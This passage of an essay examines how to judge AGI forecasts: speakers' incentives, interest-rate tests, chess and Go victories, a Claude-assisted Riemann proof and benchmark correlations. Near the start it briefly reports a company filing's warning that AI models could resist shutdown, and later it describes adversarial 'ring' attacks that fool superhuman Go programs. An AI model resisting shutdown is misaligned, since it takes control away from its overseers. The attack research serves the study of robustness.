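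CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also said its models could resist being shut down and the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave no assurance that it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

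These warnings are not forecasts, because lawyers include dangers that the company considers remote. A company that leaves out a risk may have to compensate investors, while one that lists an unlikely risk loses very little. The law can't be the whole explanation, though. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which draws on Reuters' account of a September draft, reports that Anthropic gave about 80 of its 261 main pages (31%) to risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June, was subject to the same law but gave about 38 of 277 (14%).

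Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger because it wants to look like a normal company. It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most failures of control as ordinary engineering problems. The Associated Press reports that the shares rose 17% on their first day, so investors evidently weren't put off.

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the business depends on AI that builds better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In an amended filing, the company said it may soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It added that it had not found any current model to be past that threshold, and that it did not expect Claude to be able to design its successors safely without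 meaningful human oversight.

Anthropic gave a less cautious account in June, when it was preparing to go public. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) describes, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the company's new code, and that engineers were delivering about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They presented this as a step towards recursive self-improvement. Fortune reports that the company urged an industry-wide pause, but the same figures could attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

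The law restrains some optimistic claims more than others. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic's warning that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Investors could sue within a year or two over a misleading statement about revenue, but suing over the September draft's argument that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than electricity or the internet did would be much harder. A prospectus is therefore a better guide to the next few quarters than to human-level AI. Anthropic gives no date for AGI in the parts these reports describe.

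### Interests on the other side

People who fear AI, or doubt it, have interests too. Much research on AI risk depends on a small number of philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), one of the most influential models of AI timelines. It estimates when computers will have enough power to match the brain. Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation about jobs also applies to grants: a donor worried about AI will tend to choose researchers who share the worry, so the research can lean towards alarm without anybody misreporting a result.

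RAND paid for the review by Sarma and colleagues partly with philanthropic gifts, and says that donors have no influence over its findings. Five of the review's eight recommendations are about strengthening research on forecasting. The review names RAND among the organisations already doing some of this work and asks governments and philanthropists to pay for more of it. Researchers often conclude that their subject needs more research. The review may well be right that this one does, but a reader who discounts Altman's enthusiasm for data centres should also discount these recommendations somewhat.

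Authors and consultants can benefit from promoting either alarm or doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book raising alarm, while *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by Narayanan and Kapoor, and *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, express doubt. An author known for one position loses readers, speaking invitations and perhaps clients by abandoning it. A consultant can sell advice on preparing for AGI to one client and advice on ignoring the hype to another.

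LeCun now has a direct financial interest in being right about the limits of language models. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the kind of AI that he thinks language models cannot become. If language models reach human level first, his company will have much less to sell. But he published his main objections in 2022, while he still worked at Meta, so his opinions more likely led him to start the company than the reverse.

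University researchers have reasons to resent AI companies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' University College London survey, a majority of AI researchers thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities. When asked for their greatest worry, a few wrote that leading research no longer happens in universities, or that only rich organisations can afford the computing. If scaling is enough to reach human-level AI, a professor without a data centre has little to contribute, and so has reason to hope that some other idea is needed.

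Anthropic's offering alone was several hundred times larger than the CAN$300 million that supports Bengio's LawZero. But a person's bias depends on what they stand to lose, so a writer whose whole income comes from doubting AI may be under more pressure than a salaried engineer who could easily find another job.

### Whether the bias can be measured

If working for a company makes researchers more optimistic, those in industry should give earlier dates for HLMI than those in universities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found no clear connection between working in industry and HLMI forecasts. This is evidence against a large effect on ordinary researchers' beliefs, though the survey could have missed a small one.

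O'Donovan and colleagues asked about attitudes instead of dates, and simple self-interest does not explain the answers. Hype was the main worry of 7% of researchers in firms, compared with 4% of the others, who were presumably in universities. If the two groups were alike, a difference this large would appear by chance in only about 2 of every 100,000 surveys. People in firms may worry more because they see the marketing up close, or because they would suffer if investors lost faith.

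Training data is a better test because companies clearly save money if they can use any public text or image without asking. Yet 43% of industry researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47% of academic researchers. On other questions, industry researchers' answers did lean the way their employers would like. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities or research organisations, and they were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

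Neither survey is good evidence about the people who make the most prominent forecasts. "Industry" includes thousands of firms that are not trying to build AGI, and hardly any respondents can have been chief executives. The surveys can pick up sincere differences between the sectors, whether from self-selection or from gradual persuasion at work. They will miss deliberate exaggeration, which takes place in public, because answering a research questionnaire does not help anyone raise capital. To measure exaggeration, a researcher would have to compare what executives tell investors with what they say in private.

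Following the same people as they change jobs would also help. If money shapes their views, people who leave a company should start giving later dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. He kept forecasting superintelligence within a few years, so a financial interest in OpenAI cannot explain his forecast. But he also went on to lead a forecasting group known for its early dates, and a few well-known departures cannot show what usually happens.

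### What investment and interest rates imply

People can make claims they don't believe, so some people look at how companies spend their money. Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. Sarma and colleagues treat the $300 billion a year that companies spend on AI as a costly signal, because the companies will lose a lot of money if AI falls short of expectations.

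Heavy investment is weaker evidence than it looks that a company expects AGI, because a company can spend a great deal on an outcome it considers unlikely. Suppose a company believes it would lose $1 trillion if a competitor built AGI first, and that spending $50 billion would prevent this. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 5%, since 5% of $1 trillion is $50 billion. An outsider can therefore infer only that the company puts the chance above 5%. The threshold is lower still if the data centres would earn money without AGI. They may well do so, since the Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

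Sarma and colleagues also object that the argument is circular. The companies investing most are often the ones forecasting AGI soonest. They use their forecasts to justify the investment, and other people then cite the investment as support for the forecasts. The two are not independent, so anyone who counts both is counting one opinion twice. The review is not entirely consistent about this, since its summary table rates capital investment "high" for robustness, which it defines partly as independence.

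Interest rates could provide a more neutral test, because most bond traders have no AI product to promote. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed it in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They argue that people who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and that people who expect to be dead have less reason still. If many people expected transformative AI soon, then, whether they hoped for it or feared it, they would save less and borrow more. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise. In a standard economic model, the real rate is roughly

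r = ρ + θg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, it would be 31%.

Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, because thirty-year real rates in the United States were below 2% at the time. Traders could be wrong, but then anyone confident that transformative AI was coming could make money by betting that rates would rise.

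The test works much better against confident forecasts than against moderate ones. Suppose growth will stay at 2% for twenty years, and that investors see some chance of it then jumping to 30% for ten years. The model gives these rates on a thirty-year bond:

| Chance of the jump in growth | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| 100% | About 12% |

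A 20% chance of explosive economic growth adds less than one percentage point to interest rates. A bond pays the same amount whether or not the boom comes, but people value the money far more if it doesn't, so the price mostly reflects that possibility. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy can easily move rates by as much. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that traders did not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they did little to show whether traders gave it a 20% chance.

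The direction of the effect is also in some doubt. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If rates rose now, the cause could be heavy borrowing by technology companies to build data centres. The test also concerns growth and extinction, so it would miss an AGI that changed the economy slowly.

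### How much to discount a claim

Someone who hears a claim from an interested speaker should ask how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose a listener gives a 20% chance to the statement that a company will have AGI within five years. The company's chief executive then announces that it will. If he would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false, the new probability is

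(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74, or about 24%.

The announcement raises the probability by four percentage points, because he would probably have made it anyway. Suppose the same statement comes from someone who would say it with probability 0.6 if it were true and only 0.1 if it were false, perhaps because it would embarrass her. The new probability is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure them precisely for a real speaker, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The second speaker's announcement is much more informative, even though she is less likely than the first to announce a true result.

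An enthusiast's silence can be more informative than his announcements. By these numbers, the chief executive would stop promising AGI with probability 0.1 if it were coming and 0.3 if it were not. If he does stop, the listener's estimate should fall from 20% to about 8%. It is also a mistake to treat the opinions of people who share an incentive as independent evidence. If ten such executives independently promised AGI, the estimate would rise from 20% to about 76%. But if they all promise it because they are raising money, the other nine add almost nothing to the first.

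According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A company competing for investors and recruits would rather announce the opposite, so the report deserves more weight than a boast would. But it still warrants some doubt, because a company may also want to reassure regulators worried about self-improving AI.

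At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the October report may be compatible, if the laboratory now needs AI's help just to keep up its usual pace. If they conflict, the October report is the better evidence because, unlike his interview remark, it gives figures and runs against the company's commercial interest.

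These incentives are a reason to doubt claims that a listener has to take on trust. They don't refute an argument, because a reader can check its premises and reasoning without trusting the person who makes it. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after shares in Anthropic, his employer, began trading, when good news about Claude was worth a great deal to the company. That was a reason to doubt his word, but the Lean community could check the proof without trusting him.

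## What machine victories at single tasks have shown

When a machine beats people at a difficult task, some people conclude that machines will soon match humans at everything. They assume that the machine must have broad human intelligence, because a person who plays chess brilliantly can usually also learn a language or plan a journey. Chess and Go are good tests of this assumption because researchers know how the machines won and what became of their methods.

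### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how people had long treated skill at chess as a strong sign of general intelligence. The Computer History Museum traces AI researchers' interest in games to a Western tradition that ranks logic above bodily, emotional and social skills.

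In *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

In theory, a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. But Ensmenger puts a typical master's game at 84 turns, with about 38 legal moves at each, which gives 38⁸⁴ or roughly 10¹³³ possible games. Practical programs look only a few turns ahead. They score each position they reach, then work backwards, assuming the machine will choose the highest score on its turns and the opponent the lowest. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions worth +3 and −5 to the machine, while move B offers the opponent +1 or 0. Move A is worth −5 and move B 0, so the program plays B.

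This procedure, minimax, has a shortcut. If the program has already found that B is worth 0, it can abandon A as soon as it sees the −5, without checking the opponent's other replies. Looking six turns ahead means scoring about 3 billion positions without the shortcut, but only about 110,000 with it if the program always examines the best moves first.

In 1980 Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, won the world computer championship. Many AI researchers had expected strong play to require more human-like judgement about which moves deserve attention, but *Computer Chess and Search* calls Belle's play-off victory perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. Cray Blitz, which won in 1983, had originally saved time by discarding some moves early, but its programmers gave that up once they had a faster computer.

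IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, it had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Its knowledge of chess came from its designers, who aimed to build in every scoring rule they could find in chess books and to add rules for every known weakness of computer players.

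That method was little use for most other work. It needs exact rules, a manageable number of moves and a reliable way to score a position, and a doctor or a manager rarely has any of these. John McCarthy, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, said that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves. The method didn't even work well for Go, where a player often has more than 200 legal moves and nobody could write down a good scoring rule. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and distracted researchers from more general ideas. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that a machine could play superb chess, but building one revealed much less about the human mind than they had hoped.

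### Go

A victory at Go looked like better evidence of general intelligence because Deep Blue's approach had failed there. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo searched ahead, but it used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. The networks learned first from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

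AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without records of human games. It used the same method for all three, starting with only the rules and playing millions of games against itself, and it beat a leading program in each. It was more general than earlier game programs because one learning procedure replaced the expert knowledge that people used to write separately for each game.

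But the method was more general than the programs it produced. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the Go network couldn't play chess. All three games have fixed rules, no hidden information and a definite result, so a computer can generate as much practice as it needs. DeepMind later used similar methods to search for mathematical proofs, where a proof checker gives an equally definite result. Management is much harder to practise this way, because a company can't repeat the same year with different decisions to find out which ones work.

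Even superhuman Go programs turned out to have a surprising weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. The new program won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs.

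The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo made ten million search steps per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

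Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

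KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of its games. They also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, beat it 81% of the time. A Go program with a different kind of neural network also lost to ring attacks.

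Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that those copies don't create. The contest was somewhat unfair to KataGo, since the attackers could practise endlessly against an opponent that was not allowed to learn. A human champion who couldn't learn between games might have blind spots too. But people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it even after training on many examples.

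### How well the objections have held up

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that early optimism about AI rested on a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any success is a step towards the final goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) compares this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky, which the climber cannot do however high he gets.

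In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists this as one of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The other three are assuming that whatever is easy for humans is easy for machines, describing programs in words that imply human abilities, and treating intelligence as something that happens only in the brain. Enough has happened since 2021 to judge how useful these warnings were.

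Chess is a good example of the first-step fallacy. But Mitchell also gave GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as an example, and that choice looks much worse today. With more computing power and further training, developers turned next-word prediction into systems that hold conversations, write software and help to prove difficult theorems. Few critics had expected text prediction to produce such a wide range of abilities. GPT-3 was certainly a step towards machines far more general than Deep Blue, though perhaps not towards human-level AI.

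Identifying the first-step fallacy shows only that an early success doesn't guarantee a later one. It doesn't help us predict which successes will lead further. Dreyfus goes well beyond this when he says there is no reason to believe that AI is even possible. AI could still be possible if this argument for it is bad.

Moravec's paradox makes a more definite prediction. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, describing the human brain as holding a billion years of experience of the world. Sensing and movement have been evolving for much longer than abstract reasoning. We see and walk so well, and with so little conscious effort, that we don't notice how hard it is.

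Machines mastered advanced mathematics before housework, as the paradox implied they would. The paradox also fits the researchers' forecast that wiring a new house will be among the last tasks AI learns. But Mitchell listed "carrying on a conversation" among the effortless human activities that are hardest for machines, and the following year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation.

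Moravec's own explanation fits this better than Mitchell's version does. Language evolved much more recently than sight and movement, so on evolutionary grounds it might well be easier to automate, even though conversation feels effortless. Another explanation is that the internet contains an enormous amount of text but very few records of what a hand feels as it folds a shirt. If a shortage of data is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it, but progress will probably be slower if the skills themselves are more complicated. This matters for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work.

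Mitchell takes her warning about language from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. Mitchell thinks the names of tests mislead people in the same way. When programs outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, headlines announced that computers were becoming better readers than humans, although the programs could often find the answers through statistical shortcuts.

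IBM's Watson is a good example of the danger. In 2011, the year it won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, an IBM executive said it could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022. But later language models can answer detailed questions about documents they have never seen, so a claim that a machine can read isn't always wishful thinking. McDermott's advice to check what a program does, whatever its name is, is still sound.

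The claim that intelligence needs a body has fared worst. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on perception, movement and emotion, and she criticises Geoffrey Hinton for expecting larger networks to understand documents at a human level. Networks without bodies have since become very good at working with documents. Defenders can reply that these networks learned from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but it means that a machine can get much of the benefit of a body second-hand. The claim remains more plausible for physical work.

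Mitchell also warned that deep-learning systems make unpredictable mistakes in situations unlike their training data, and the attacks on KataGo confirmed this a year later. She left open whether larger networks and more data might be enough for human-like understanding, so the success of language models doesn't refute her whole argument.

### Skill and the ability to learn

The AI researcher François Chollet offered a more precise account of what chess and Go had failed to show. He argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. Intelligence, on his definition, is how efficiently a system learns new skills. A much simplified version of his formula is

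intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Deep Blue had a lot of built-in knowledge, while AlphaZero had very little but needed far more games than any person could play in a lifetime. Both would score poorly beside a child who learns a new board game in an afternoon, even though either would easily beat the child at chess.

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Leading AI models did poorly on the puzzles for several years, but *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models have now nearly mastered the first edition. The paper examines whether these models have learned rules they could reuse in closely related problems, or only how to produce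 the right grid.

This is awkward for anyone who took ARC as a test of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet and his colleagues have released harder editions, which opens them to the complaint that they raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. But a score alone does not measure efficiency, which Chollet cares about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

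ARC also tests only the learning that happens within a single puzzle, whereas a new employee keeps learning for months. *Continual-ARC* (2026) turns the puzzles into a long stream to test whether AI agents improve with experience. It finds that off-the-shelf agent software falls significantly short in how much it learns in unfamiliar domains.

Chollet's distinction explains the limits of Deep Blue and AlphaZero better than any of Mitchell's fallacies. It is harder to apply to language models. GPT-3's enormous amount of training should count against it, but the trained model could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a user's request. Enough training can apparently produce some ability to learn, as well as skill.

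### When a victory is strong evidence

A victory is strong evidence of general ability only if a narrow method would probably have failed. The likelihood ratio measures this:

chance of winning with general ability ÷ chance of winning without it

Multiplying the odds of a belief by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose that in 1958 someone thought a planned chess machine had a 10% chance of having general ability, or odds of 1 to 9. She thought a general machine would have a 90% chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow one only 5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18. A win would change the odds to 18 to 9, so she should then put the chance of general ability at 67%.

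By 1997 she would have known how much a computer could achieve by search. If she then gave a narrow machine an 80% chance of winning, the same victory would hardly change her mind. The numbers are invented, and all three rows start from the same 10% chance of general ability.

| What the observer knows | Chance that a narrow machine wins | Likelihood ratio | Chance of general ability after a win |
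|---|---|---|---|
| 1958: good chess seems to need broad intelligence | 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 1980: Belle has shown the power of search | 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1997: search and fast chips seem to be enough | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |

Chess had therefore lost most of its value as evidence of general ability before Kasparov played Deep Blue. Anyone who also knew that Deep Blue could only play chess could have put the chance that it had such ability close to zero.

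Believers in AI often complain that sceptics stop counting an ability as intelligent as soon as a machine has it. The complaint is fair if the sceptics can't name a narrow method that would explain the machine's success, but with chess they could. Shannon had foreseen that people might restrict their idea of thinking, and in this case they were justified because they had learned that a narrow method could succeed at chess.

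A single system that succeeds at many unrelated tasks is much stronger evidence of general ability than one that succeeds at a single task. If a narrow system has a 50% chance at each of five independent tasks and a general one has a 90% chance, the chance of succeeding at all five is about 3% for the narrow system and 59% for the general one. The general system is thus about 19 times as likely to succeed at all five, but only 1.8 times as likely to succeed at any given one. This calculation does not apply to five separate programs each built for one task, or to AlphaZero's three games, which are too alike to count as independent.

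### Judging a new feat

Judging a new feat requires knowing how the machine did it. It may have searched through millions of possibilities or used a shortcut in the test, or the answers may have been in its training data. A machine that succeeds in one of these ways can still be useful, as chess programs are to players who want to study their games. But its success is weak evidence about work where the same method isn't available.

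It also matters how much people built specifically for the task, including hand-written rules, special training data, hardware and human guidance during the attempt. Deep Blue needed chips that only played chess, while AlphaZero learned from just the rules and a great deal of practice. GPT-3 could do a range of tasks without its developers building it for each one, which was a reason in 2020 to take it more seriously than Deep Blue as a step towards general AI.

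The final test is what else the same system can do without further training. Another product with the same brand name doesn't count, and neither does a new network trained by the same method, although the new network's success may show that the method is general. Testers should try the system on unrelated tasks and on unfamiliar versions of the task it has just won. KataGo could beat any professional in an ordinary game of Go and still lose to a ring-of-stones tactic that a beginner could learn to avoid.

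## What the uneven abilities of today's models support

Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude, which helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, also writes software, draws floor plans and learns unfamiliar games, so the old complaint that a champion program has only one skill does not apply to it. But Claude does some of these things far better than others, and people who accept the proof disagree about what it implies about Claude's ability to do other work.

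### The dispute over the Riemann proof

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard estimate of that number is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million. Alpöge and Claude also proved a more general version. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed a second version of the proof, which has 76,000 lines instead of 17 million.

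Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded that a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back in other fields. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

Wang reasons from what happened after December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to do very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. According to Business Today, he thinks the hardest problems in that competition took more sheer intellect than everyday engineering or business. The models couldn't do those jobs because they lacked specialist knowledge and the ability to act on their own. Over the next two years, developers filled many of those gaps, and AI became good at coding and cybersecurity. Wang expects this to happen again on a larger scale. He considers the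 Riemann hypothesis harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other academic field, including AI research, so he thinks models are already intelligent enough for those problems.

This assumes a single scale of difficulty, on which a machine that can do the hardest thing can do everything easier. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that. Everyday engineering may seem easy to people only because they use abilities they don't notice, such as sensing that a client wants something other than what he asked for. Wang's list of gaps is also loosely defined. If he can call any remaining weakness "know-how", no failure could count against his claim. And experiments may take a long time however clever the experimenter is, for example when a trial has to follow patients for five years.

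His two-year record is still evidence, because many people in 2024 doubted that skill at competition mathematics would lead to anything useful. But coding and cybersecurity resemble mathematics in that a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs or a break-in succeeded. A computer can check much less of the work in biology and economics, so success in coding is weaker evidence about those fields.

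Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, went further than Wang and reportedly took the proof to show that superintelligence had arrived (NDTV, 2026). The definition used by Genewein and colleagues requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain. A proof in one domain can't establish that, particularly when a mathematician steered the work.

Yann LeCun replied to Musk that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" that still lacked level-5 autonomous driving. Level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions a human driver could manage. LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

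LeCun's facts are mostly right, but his driving example is weaker than it seems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes driverless vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment, with promising early safety records. These cars fall short of level 5 because their operators restrict where and when they drive, but those limits may not matter to a passenger who only wants to cross town. Robots support his argument better, since the same report finds that they struggle in unstructured environments, such as an ordinary home.

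LeCun is right that present systems learn to drive very inefficiently. Some readers fairly objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, not 20 hours. But 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 99,000 hours, and a billion hours is ten thousand times as many. The teenager also spent hardly any of those 17 years driving. Evolution may account for some of the difference.

LeCun's examples are good evidence against Musk's claim, because a machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to tidy a kitchen. They do little to rebut Wang, who was writing mainly about research. We can also learn little from them about Claude in particular, since driverless cars run on separate systems built for driving.

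Andrew Gordon Wilson, who studies machine learning at New York University, distinguished proving a conjecture from inventing a theory. Riemann had already supplied the conjecture, and any argument that passed the checks would be enough. A person inventing a theory has to decide what needs explaining and which concepts might explain it, and no program can certify that those choices are good. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, makes a similar distinction. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the foundation's view that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them. The foundation plans a test of invention for early 2027.

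Wilson's distinction describes today's models fairly well, but it isn't sharp, because a hard proof often requires new concepts along the way. It also may not hold for long, because there are signs that models are beginning to contribute ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

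### Whether abilities rise together

Wang's case would be stronger if a model that is outstanding at mathematics were usually outstanding at everything else. Researchers can study this by comparing many models' scores on the same benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. A correlation of 1 between two benchmarks means that the models' scores fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and a correlation of 0 means that the scores have no straight-line relationship. Researchers can then use factor analysis to look for a common factor, a single number for each model that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models' scores across all the tests.

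Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as tests from the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the differences in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports 79% for 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks. The share was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, perhaps because that analysis included more varied tests, such as understanding videos and building a factory in a computer game.

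Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on this pattern, using results from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Four of the twelve benchmarks Zhu analyzed imitate paid professional tasks or jobs that involve using several software tools. These four did not form a separate factor, and a model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its score on each one. So the models that do best on academic tests generally also do best on tests resembling office work.

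But much of the common factor may reflect when a model came out. Among children aged 4 to 14, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the link almost disappears. Newer models are likewise better at nearly everything, and Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor. When he adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 versions, that drop could be due to chance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for the size of older models, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

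A common factor also can't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no effect on the analysis. The factor compares models with one another rather than with people, so it could be very large even if every model were very bad at running a business.

It also doesn't show what causes the pattern. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference would appear on tasks that nobody has trained a model to do, where we should expect improvement only in the deep world.

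Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because it found a second, smaller pattern in the scores. Some models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and most of the extreme cases were versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not improved its models' mathematics to the same degree. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which supports the same explanation, though Epoch AI accepts that such training might improve other abilities too.

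### What a correlation predicts

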